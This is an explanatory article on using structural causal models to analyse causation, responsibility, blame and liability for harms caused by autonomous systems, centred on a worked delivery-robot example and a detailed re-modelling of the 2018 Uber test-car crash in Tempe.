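# Structural causal models of responsibility for harms caused by autonomous systems

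## What is a structural causal model, and what does it say about a harm?

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a situation depend on one another. It consists of variables, which stand for things that may or may not happen, and equations, which determine each variable's value from the values of others. A graph with arrows shows these dependencies. Agronomists, economists and epidemiologists use these models to study effects across whole populations, while philosophers and computer scientists use them to work out what caused one particular event. The second use matters for autonomous systems, which are machines, such as self-driving cars and crewless ships, that act without a person directing each move. When one of them injures somebody, it is often unclear who caused the injury.

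Many people usually contribute to a harm caused by an autonomous system. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists data scientists, designers, safety engineers, operators, managers and regulators among those who shape what an AI system does. The system may also do the damage while no human is acting. Investigators can use a structural causal model to determine whether the injury would still have happened if a particular sensor had worked or a particular person had acted, assuming that the model's equations are correct and that events went as the investigators believe. The model cannot settle which of the people involved should pay or apologise.

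### The parts of the model

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) defines a causal model M as a pair (S, F). The signature S consists of a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, and, for each variable, the range R of values it can take. For each endogenous variable X, F contains one function that takes the values of all the other variables and returns the value of X.

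Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent background conditions that the investigator takes for granted. Endogenous variables get their values from the model's equations. Only endogenous variables can count as causes, so the modeller's choice of which variables to make endogenous limits what can be identified as a cause of the harm.

The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a programming language. In X = Y + U, if Y is 3 and U is 2, then X becomes 5. But if someone sets X to 9 by hand, Y stays at 3. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, suggests that this asymmetry is why causation runs in one direction, for example from a dropped match to a forest fire and not the reverse.

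The causal graph has a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever the equation for Y uses X. It holds less information than the equations. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) gives the case of Suzy and Billy, who both have stones ready to throw at a window. The graph has an arrow from Suzy's throw to Billy's whether he throws only when she does or only when she doesn't. It therefore shows that her throw influences his, but not whether it makes him throw or keeps him from throwing.

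Most of this work assumes that the arrows never form a loop. Given a context (a complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables), the equations then have exactly one solution, which we can find by working through the variables in order. Driving is full of apparent loops, since speed affects braking and braking affects speed. Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that time stamps remove these loops by making speed at one second and speed at two seconds separate variables.

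The equations are also deterministic. If a sensor fails one day in a thousand, the modeller uses an exogenous variable to represent the factors that determine whether it fails and, where useful, assigns probabilities to the possible contexts.

### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a pavement. It will hit a person if its obstacle sensor fails and the remote supervisor does not stop it. Three endogenous variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: Fail (the sensor fails), Stop (the supervisor stops the robot) and Hit (the robot hits the person). There are two exogenous variables. U₁ stands for whatever decides whether the sensor fails, such as dirt or a worn cable. U₂ stands for whatever decides whether the supervisor presses the button, such as attention or the number of other robots on the screen. The equations are:

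- Fail = U₁
- Stop = U₂
- Hit = Fail × (1 − Stop)

The product in the last line equals 1 only when Fail is 1 and Stop is 0. In the graph, Fail and Stop each have an arrow to Hit. By drawing no arrow between Fail and Stop, the modeller assumes that the supervisor's conduct does not depend on whether the sensor has failed. If the console sounded an alarm whenever the sensor failed, the modeller would need to add an arrow from Fail to Stop and change the equation for Stop.

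On the day of the accident the sensor failed and the supervisor did nothing, so the context is U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0. The equations give Fail = 1, then Stop = 0, then Hit = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The robot hits the person, as it actually did. This is the only one of the four possible contexts that ends in a collision.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. If we replace Stop = U₂ with Stop = 1, the context does not change, so Fail is still 1, but Hit is now 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. So if the supervisor had stopped the robot, it would not have hit the person. This kind of statement about what would have happened is called a counterfactual. Halpern writes this one as `(M, u) ⊨ [Stop ← 1](Hit = 0)`, where u is the context.

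U₂ remains 0, so the supervisor is still distracted, and the button goes down by some means outside the model. Hitchcock pictures this as breaking the arrow into the variable, and compares it to the "small miracle" by which the philosopher David Lewis imagined a counterfactual coming true. An intervention on a variable can change only that variable and those downstream of it. Ordinary inference can also run upstream. A detective who *learns* that the supervisor pressed the button may conclude that the supervisor was paying attention, but someone who *sets* Stop to 1 may not.

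Setting Fail to 0 and leaving Stop at its original equation also gives Hit = 0. The sensor's failure and the supervisor's inaction are therefore both but-for causes. A but-for cause is an event without which the harm would not have happened, and courts ordinarily use this test for causation. The model does not rank the two causes. It also omits how long the supervisor had to react, who bought a cheap sensor, and whether anybody owed the pedestrian a duty of care. An investigator can add variables for some of these things and may then get different answers.

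### General causation and the causes of one event

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns what causes what in general, from actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. "Texting causes crashes" is a claim about type causation, while "her texting caused this crash" is a claim about actual causation. The truth of the first does not establish the second. For example, if she was texting at a red light when a lorry ran into her from behind, her texting did not cause the crash. Halpern's example of actual causation is an accident caused by a car's faulty brakes, and not by the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness, though rain and drunkenness both cause plenty of accidents.

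Claims of actual causation depend on how events played out, and people mostly make them afterwards. Hitchcock adds that these are the claims that bear on moral responsibility and legal liability. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, apply the same distinction between type and actual causation to AI research. Statistical machine learning often uses type causation, for instance to avoid predictions that rest on accidental correlations. Finding out which system, or which part of it, caused a given harm requires reasoning about actual causation.

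The robot model's equations hold in all four contexts and express general knowledge about sensors, buttons and robots, while the context supplies the facts of one day. This distinction also answers the natural objection that it is circular to define causation with a model already full of causal relationships. Halpern and Pearl reply that they want to get from general causal knowledge, such as the laws of physics, to the causes of a single event, and never set out to reduce causation to something non-causal. The reply is fair, but it means the verdict is only as good as the general knowledge behind it. Engineers can say with confidence what a stop button does, but it is harder to write an equation for how a neural network would have classified the same pedestrian in a different coat.

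### Cause, responsibility, blame, accountability, liability

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart invented a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean, as Johnson recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. A court found him criminally responsible for negligence, but he kept insisting that the winter storms were responsible. Discussions of AI have the same ambiguity, and five words in particular need to be distinguished.

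A *cause* is an event that brought about the harm on that occasion, such as a storm, a failed sensor or a button that nobody pressed. Porter and colleagues don't require it to be the main cause.

*Responsibility* is the broadest of the five. Porter and colleagues use it for a relation between an actor and an occurrence. The actor may have caused the occurrence, have had a role with duties attached, or be legally liable or morally responsible for it. The word also has a technical meaning in the formal literature. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; journal version 2004) defines a degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close an event came to being decisive. In the robot example, the sensor's failure and the supervisor's inaction both score 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total.

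*Blame* depends on what an agent believed, or ought to have believed, before acting. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death. If the doctor had no idea of the side effect, the degree of blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs. But a lawyer will argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high by the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Chockler and Halpern say that even this is not a moral verdict, because their definitions leave out intentions and the other actions the agent could have taken. Authors also use these terms differently. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) roughly equate another account's "responsibility"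 with what they call blameworthiness, and its "blame" with blameworthiness together with intention.

In Porter and colleagues' account, an actor is morally *accountable* when others may fittingly resent what the actor did, demand an apology or impose a punishment. This requires that the actor fell short of some duty. Having to explain one's reasons is weaker than being accountable, and the matter can end when others accept the explanation.

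*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by breaching it. Only legal persons can be liable, and AI systems are not legal persons. Porter and colleagues also hold that AI systems are not moral agents. On that view, the robot can be causally responsible for the injury and can have had tasks to carry out, but it cannot be legally liable or morally responsible.

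Suppose the supervisor was watching closely but the video link froze. The supervisor's failure to press the button is still a but-for cause of the injury, but the supervisor deserves little blame, and the company that ran the link may well be liable.

### Causation without responsibility, and the reverse

Most writers treat causation as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Porter and colleagues write that an actor with no causal connection to a harm is not "in the ballpark" for liability or moral responsibility. A further condition concerns control. Johnson describes a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack. The failure to stop caused the collision, but the driver may not be blameworthy. Another condition concerns knowledge. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) defines responsibility for AI systems using a causal condition and a condition on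 what the agent was aware of. Dastani and Yazdanpanah adopt a requirement from the philosophers Braham and van Hees that the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A self-driving car with broken brakes and barriers on both sides of the road fails that requirement, regardless of its software's output.

People still tend to infer blame from causation. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They rightly object that nobody can learn how an injury came about without talking about causes. Inferring blame from causation does the most damage to the person closest to the harm. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried liability. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent,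 but point to earlier omissions in the vehicle's design and the company's safety culture that also contributed.

Somebody can also be responsible for a harm without having caused it. An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee committed. Johnson also cites strict liability, under which a company pays for a defective product even if it took every possible care. But the company did make the product, so this example shows liability without fault more clearly than liability without causation. The oldest case is the captain, or master, of a ship. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships under which the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026). In a model of a particular collision, it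 may be that no intervention on the master's actions would change the outcome. The master is still responsible for the ship, because a rule outside the model's equations assigns that responsibility. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a commentary from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, warns that naming a person achieves little unless that person also has the information, authority and practical means to act.

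In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that even moral responsibility does not require causation. That remains a minority position, and the formal work on AI mostly builds on the ordinary view that it does.

### Where the method came from

Structural equations go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the framework used here was set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1995. The but-for test can miss a cause. If two fires are advancing on a house and fire A gets there first and burns it, the house would have burned without fire A, so the test wrongly rules out fire A as a cause. Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Chockler and Halpern based their degree of responsibility on the 2001 version. Engineers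 were early users of this work. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes an IBM tool for checking hardware designs that marks the causes of a failure as red dots on a timing diagram. Applications to autonomous systems have multiplied in 2026. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) covers software-controlled machines in general, and *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers the failures of an autonomous car. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts with two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction, and *AUDITA* (2026) treats the absence of a halt message from any AI agent as a separate variable. Computation still limits these methods. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues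 (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause of an event, and show that it is practical on random models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables. The robot example has three variables, but a model with a variable for every sensor reading in the last few seconds before a crash would have far more than 15.

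## How is a real accident turned into variables and equations?

The delivery robot's accident was imaginary, so three variables could describe it completely. A real accident leaves hours of logs, video and interviews. Somebody has to decide which facts from these records become variables and which equations connect them, and a mistake in either choice can make the wrong company count as a cause in the model.

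The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-documented example. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a test car hit her at 39 mph. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

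### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in order to prevent others, and does not assign fault or blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's driving software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
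| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause before acting |
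| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

Two features of the software's design kept it from predicting Herzberg's path. First, it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history, and often as a stationary one. Second, Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

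By 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software waited one second before doing anything. Uber had added this pause because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the car only began to slow down.

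The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set this brake to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB the same two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

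The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). It traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023).

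### Seven variables and three designs

Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, a paper written with Alexander Pretschner, models the crash with seven endogenous variables, each either true (1) or false (0):

- P: the car hits the pedestrian
- T: the car takes evasive action
- D: the operator tries to change the car's course
- S: Uber's software tries to change it
- E: Volvo's emergency brake tries to change it
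- V: the emergency brake is enabled, which the model treats as Volvo's doing
- U: Uber influences the software or the emergency brake

Three exogenous variables set U, V and D directly. The other four variables have equations, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the operator can take over at any moment, the equations are:

- S = U
- E = V when U is 0, and E = 0 when U is 1
- T = S ∨ E ∨ D
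- P = ¬T

So the software behaves as Uber intended, Uber can switch off Volvo's brake, and the car hits the pedestrian unless the software, the brake or the operator acts.

Kacianka and Pretschner compare this design with two others. In one, the operator's commands pass through the software, which moderates them. The arrow from D then runs to S instead of T, and the equations become S = U ∨ D and T = S ∨ E. In the other, the operator has no influence, so D has no outgoing arrow and the equations are S = U and T = S ∨ E.

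Comparing the designs shows who could be accountable for a collision under each. When the operator can take over, both she and Uber affect T, and it is unclear which of them to hold accountable. Kacianka and Pretschner note that the same confusion followed the real crash. When the software moderates her commands, both still affect T, and somebody has to establish who has the final say. When she has no influence, setting D to 1 does not prevent the collision, so she cannot be a cause of it and, on their account, cannot be accountable. If Uber has also switched off Volvo's brake, Uber is the only agent who could be accountable. They find this last design attractive for its clarity, but observe that companies may prefer to keep a human in the loop, because the machine can then make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

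The two designs have different graphs, but their equations produce the same outcome in every context. Substituting the equations for S and E into the one for T gives T = U ∨ V ∨ D both when the operator can take over and when the software moderates her. An operator who brakes always succeeds, even in the design that supposedly lets the software overrule her. In that design's graph, her command passes through the software, but no equation lets the software block it. Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that the model would need another relation if either party could override the other.

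### Matching the graph to a definition of accountability

Kacianka and Pretschner find out who must answer for a collision by comparing the graph of a system with the graph of a definition of accountability. They first choose the event that matters, here a collision with a pedestrian, and identify the possible agents. Agents must be natural or legal persons, which leaves Uber, Volvo and the operator. Kacianka and Pretschner then choose a definition of accountability and check whether the system's graph contains the pattern that the definition requires. If it doesn't, the designers must change the system or choose another definition.

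Kacianka and Pretschner take one of their definitions of accountability from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. An agent has power over some area and must account for its decisions to a principal, who has the right to demand an explanation and to punish the agent for failing to give one. For example, a government is an agent and its voters are the principal. Kacianka and Pretschner translate the definition into a chain, agent → mediator → effect, with another arrow from the agent to the principal. A mediator is anything that transmits the agent's action, such as the power steering between a driver's hands and the wheels. At this stage, the match depends only on which arrows exist, not on the equations.

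In the design where the operator can take over, her chain D → T → P fits the pattern exactly. Uber's chain U → S → T → P has an extra step, but U and S can merge because S always equals U. Volvo's chain V → E → T → P works only when Uber does not interfere with the brake. None of the graphs contains a principal, so Kacianka and Pretschner give that role to the authorities, who would need enough evidence to understand what the agent did.

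RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) is a framework that companies use to assign tasks. Its causal graph must include one accountable person who instructs the agent, a discussion with the people consulted, and someone who learns of the result. The crash model has no variables for any of these, so it cannot satisfy RACI. Kacianka and Pretschner find this unsurprising, since there is no time to consult anyone just before a crash.

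But these results depend heavily on what the modeller chose to include in the graph. The operator fits Lindberg's pattern most neatly only because her part of the graph has the fewest steps. Adding a variable for whether she was watching the road, with an arrow to D, would make her chain as long as Uber's. A year earlier, in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) had drawn a different graph of the same crash, which included Uber hiring and training the operator, experts writing the procedures, and a report to the police. That graph fitted RACI very well, but Lindberg's pattern gave no clear answer because the developers had disabled the emergency brake, which formed a second route to the accident.

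The patterns have changed too. In the 2021 paper, no arrow leaves Lindberg's principal. Kacianka's doctoral thesis, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), adds one from the principal to the agent, because an agent often acts on the principal's orders. Kacianka accepts that there is no formal test yet for whether two causal models are similar enough, and that people have to be persuaded of the match. The method cannot prove who was accountable in Tempe, but it can help designers discover before an accident that nobody has the job of checking the operator.

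### Why the seven variables cannot describe the crash

The more serious fault is that U stands for two different things. Setting U to 1 makes the software take evasive action in the equation for S, but switches off Volvo's brake in the equation for E. On the night of the crash, Uber had switched off the brake, which requires U = 1, and its software did not take evasive action, which requires U = 0.

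Suppose U = 1, V = 1 and D = 0. Volvo's brake is off, as it was in the real accident, so E = 0. But S is now 1, so T = 1 and P = 0, and the car avoids Herzberg. Since T = U ∨ V ∨ D, a collision happens only when U, V and D are all 0, which is one of the eight possible contexts. Kacianka and Pretschner analyze the accident in that context.

When U is 0, Uber has not touched the brake, and E equals V. The brake is inactive because V is 0, so the model attributes the inactivity to Volvo. If we change V to 1, E and T become 1 and the collision does not happen, which makes Volvo a but-for cause. In reality, Volvo had supplied a brake with pedestrian detection, and Uber's design switched it off. Kacianka and Pretschner rule out Volvo earlier in the paper because Uber disables the brake, but that argument requires U = 1, and in that case the model produces no collision.

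They call the example highly simplified, and their main aim was to compare designs. The later model in Kacianka's thesis also fixes much of the problem. It adds the pedestrian as an eighth variable and makes U a list of settings. One entry disables the emergency brake and another improves object detection, so the model can represent a disabled brake and poor detection together. But both entries still belong to one variable, so an investigator who found that U caused the collision would not know which of Uber's decisions had made the difference.

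### Building the model again

The modeler has to define the outcome first, because it determines what counts as preventing the harm. P is again 1 if the car hits Herzberg. If the outcome were instead her death, an emergency brake that slowed the car to walking pace before impact might prevent it without preventing the collision.

The next step is to list the agents and components that could have changed the outcome. Accident reports supply many of them. Engineers may also have a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to an accident, and Kacianka's thesis gives a method for turning one into a causal model. For Tempe, the list includes Volvo and its brake, Uber and its software, and the operator. Ryan and colleagues classify seven of eight findings about the crash as causal contributions, including Uber's limited monitoring of operators, its safety culture, Herzberg's crossing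 and the lack of government oversight. Their diagram connects people and organisations to their tasks, and labels the tasks with words such as "late" and "insufficient". It has no equations, so it can't be used to calculate whether the car would have stopped if one task had gone better. The smaller model here allows that calculation, but only for the few items it includes, and widening it would add other candidates.

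The model needs variables for omissions, because almost everything that mattered in Tempe was something that did not happen. An investigator cannot ask what braking would have achieved unless the model has a variable for braking. The variables for the operator and the software must mean braking early enough and hard enough to avoid the collision. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, and the software began to slow the car. If any braking counted, both variables would be set to "braked", and the equations would wrongly predict no collision.

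Finally, decisions that somebody could have made separately need separate variables. Uber could have left Volvo's brake on without improving its own software, or improved its software and still switched off the brake. After the crash it did both. U therefore becomes two variables, one for each decision, and the model has four variables whose values come straight from the context:

- V: Volvo's emergency brake is fitted and working
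- B: Uber leaves that brake switched on
- S: Uber's software brakes in time
- D: the operator brakes in time

The other three follow from these:

- E = V ∧ B (Volvo's brake acts only if it works and Uber has left it on)
- T = S ∨ E ∨ D
- P = ¬T

On the night of the collision, V was 1 and B, S and D were all 0. That gives E = 1 ∧ 0 = 0, then T = 0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0 = 0, and P = 1. The model now reproduces the collision with every component in the state that the investigators found. A modeller should make this check before asking about causes, and U in the earlier model fails it.

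### Changing one thing at a time

To find the but-for causes, we intervene on each of the four variables in turn and leave the others at their actual values:

| Intervention | E | T | P | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| B = 1: Uber leaves the brake on | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| S = 1: the software brakes in time | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| D = 1: the operator brakes in time | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
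| V = 0: Volvo's brake is missing or broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The but-for causes were Uber's decision to switch off the brake, the software's failure to brake and the operator's failure to brake. Volvo's working brake was not a but-for cause, because the car would also have hit Herzberg without it. This reverses the seven-variable model's result for Volvo, only because the description of who did what is more accurate.

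V still affects the verdict on Uber, because if Volvo's brake had been broken, leaving it on would have made no difference and B would no longer be a but-for cause. The NTSB put the operator's inattention first and Uber's failings second, but nothing in the table supports that order. Dividing responsibility among the three causes requires a further definition.

The evidence that the real car would have behaved as the equations predict differs from row to row.

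The NTSB had a simulation of the Volvo brake, which Volvo ran with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. But Uber had switched off the brake because of radar interference, so it might not have worked this well if Uber had simply left it on. The fairest reading of B = 1 is that Uber solved the interference and then left the brake on. This was feasible, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and then ran both systems together.

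Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. They concluded that the operator would *likely* have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, which is a weaker claim than the 0 in the table.

The operator's reason for looking away has no effect on the calculation. She told the NTSB that she was using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that point, and a streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. D is 0 either way, although she would deserve less blame if she had been using the tablet, which was part of her job.

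The equation T = S ∨ E ∨ D also makes a large simplification by assuming that any one of the three braking actions would have been enough. In a real car, braking is a matter of degree, so two weak responses might together have prevented a collision that neither could prevent alone. The model can't represent this, and it treats an impact at 9 mph exactly like one at 39 mph. Kacianka's thesis gives the emergency brake a rate of deceleration instead of a yes or no, but more detailed variables improve a model only when there are measurements for them, and the thesis assumes the rate that would have saved Herzberg.

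S could also be split further. It covers the software's loss of tracking history, the one-second pause and the limit on braking, and Uber could have changed any of these without the others. Removing the pause alone would probably not have made the software stop the car, because avoiding the collision already required more braking than Uber's limit allowed. It would have alerted the operator a second earlier, but it is uncertain whether the operator could have used that second. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and did not hit her. At that distance there was no emergency to trigger the pause, so the improvement must have come from better classification and path prediction. To get that answer from the model as well as the simulation, an investigator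 needs a separate variable for each of those features.

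## What has to be fixed as external before the model can be used?

The rebuilt model of the Tempe crash has a variable for Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's brake, but none for Uber's reasons. The modeller has to choose where to stop explaining, and exogenous variables represent whatever lies beyond that point. Before asking who or what caused a harm, the modeller has to decide which outcome is in question, which agents could have acted differently, which conditions to take for granted and how far back to trace events. Changing one of these choices can exclude a company from the possible causes before any calculation starts. Once the choices are made, someone has to find out which values the exogenous variables had in the actual case, or assign probabilities to the values they may have had.

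### Only endogenous variables can be causes

By Halpern's definition, only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. An intervention works by replacing an equation, and an exogenous variable has none.

An investigator wants to know whether lightning or an arsonist's match started a forest fire, and assumes that the wood was dry and the air held enough oxygen. The investigator can represent oxygen by an exogenous variable, or leave it out and write an equation in which dry wood burns whenever someone drops a lit match. Either way, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire. For a fire on Mount Everest, where the air is thin, the investigator might make oxygen endogenous, and then its presence could well be a cause.

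Lawyers make a similar distinction between conditions, such as oxygen, and causes, such as lightning. Halpern suggests treating conditions as exogenous variables and potential causes as endogenous ones. This makes the distinction precise, but it gives no reason for classifying a particular fact as one or the other. Halpern regards that as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model better describes the world, as lawyers already do. But they can only argue about the choice if somebody notices it. A company that models its own accident could treat its decisions as exogenous, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong.

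Modellers therefore usually give an agent's choice an endogenous variable even when they don't model why the agent made it. In Kacianka and Pretschner's Tempe model, the operator's action D has the equation D = U_D, so it copies the exogenous variable U_D. U_D stands for everything that led the operator to act or not to act, which in a fuller model might include her blood alcohol level, the weather and the state of the road. Because D is a separate variable, an intervention can set it to 1 and leave U_D at 0.

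Without the copy, an investigator could still compare a context where U_D is 0 with one where it is 1. But one exogenous variable can appear in several equations. If the weather affects both the operator and the software, changing it changes both, so the comparison no longer isolates what the operator's braking would have done.

A model also rules out an agent as a cause if it represents the agent only as part of an equation. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* models a crash scene with one variable for the outcome and one for each obstacle, recording whether it is present or removed. The driving software is treated as a black box whose behavior is observed in simulation runs. In such a model, a parked van can be a cause of the crash, but the driving software cannot, because it is part of the equation for the outcome and has no variable of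 its own. This suits an engineer who wants to know which features of a scene make the software fail, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the van's owner or the car's maker is responsible.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* also puts the workings of the system into the equations, but makes the system's outputs endogenous. A wrong steering command can therefore be a cause, but the flaw that produced it still cannot.

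### What the modeller has to settle

The modeller must define the outcome, and often specify when it occurs. If the outcome is that the car hit Herzberg, a red light two streets earlier is probably irrelevant. If it is that the car hit her at that exact second, the light becomes a but-for cause, along with anything else that would have delayed the car by a moment. If it is only that Herzberg dies at some time, no intervention would prevent it. In the obstacle model, the outcome variable records whether a run with some obstacles removed ends with the same status as the original run. If the status is just "crashed", removing a van makes no difference if the car then hits a tree.

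The modeller must also fix the agents and their alternatives. Kacianka and Pretschner concede that their model sets a single operator beside two enormously complex companies. They leave out Velodyne, the maker of the car's laser sensor, which said the sensor could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. A modeller who accepts this can treat the sensor as given, but otherwise needs another variable.

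With a yes-or-no variable, the only alternative to what an agent did is its opposite. Kacianka and Pretschner note that "something else" is much harder to define outside textbook examples. The operator could have braked, steered, put her phone in a bag or refused to work alone, and these would not all have had the same effect. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) replaces present-or-absent obstacles with a model of continuous inputs, and defines a version of actual cause that accounts for distance. This is an improvement because removing a van from the street is a drastic change, when moving it half a metre might have been enough to avoid the crash.

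Modellers treat some conditions as external, such as the weather, the road, the law and the conduct of people outside the inquiry. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) treats the availability of electricity and of an operator, and the engagement of the public, as exogenous, and makes the events in the fault tree endogenous. Whether that is reasonable depends on the dispute. If the operator was absent because a manager had cut the night shift, an investigator who wants to examine that decision has to include it in the model. Roads raise the same problem because people design them. After the Tempe crash, some critics blamed Arizona's car-friendly street layout, and a model that treats the road as fixed cannot be used to assess that claim.

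The investigator must then establish the actual context, which is the set of values the exogenous variables took. The equations determine everything else from these values, so the log has to contain enough data to recover them. Kacianka and Pretschner call a system transparent when it has a structural causal model and logs enough data to set the context after an event. For the rebuilt Tempe model, the investigator must be able to tell from the log whether Volvo's brake worked, whether Uber had left it on, and whether the software and the operator braked in time. Whether the car took evasive action can be calculated from these values, but an engineer should record it anyway, because a mismatch between the recorded and calculated values would reveal a faulty equation.

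*AUDITA* builds its variables from certified messages between AI agents, except that a missing halt message gets its own variable. A message log cannot contain a command that nobody sent, so someone must separately list the interventions each agent had a duty to make. Communication that bypasses the log has no variable, so it cannot count as a cause in the model.

When the context is uncertain, the modeller needs a probability for each possible context. Adding up the probabilities of the contexts in which an event is a cause then gives the probability that it was a cause. The uncertainty may also concern the equations, and Halpern shows how to move it into the context. In the forest-fire model, a component U₃ of the exogenous variable determines whether one source of fire is enough. With L for lightning, MD for a dropped match and FF for the forest fire, the equation is:

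- FF = max(L, MD) if U₃ = 1, so either is enough
- FF = min(L, MD) if U₃ = 2, so the fire needs both

The same method gives a rough probability for the Tempe collision. Volvo simulated its brake with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the car missed her in 17. If an exogenous variable selects one of the 20, each equally likely, the probability that Uber's decision to switch off the brake was a but-for cause of the collision is 17/20, or 85 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, because nobody measured how often pedestrians move in each of those ways.

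### Moving the boundary in the Tempe model

The rebuilt model has the equations E = V ∧ B, T = S ∨ E ∨ D and P = ¬T. On the night of the crash, V was 1 because Volvo's brake worked. B was 0 because Uber had switched that brake off, and S and D were 0 because neither the software nor the operator braked in time.

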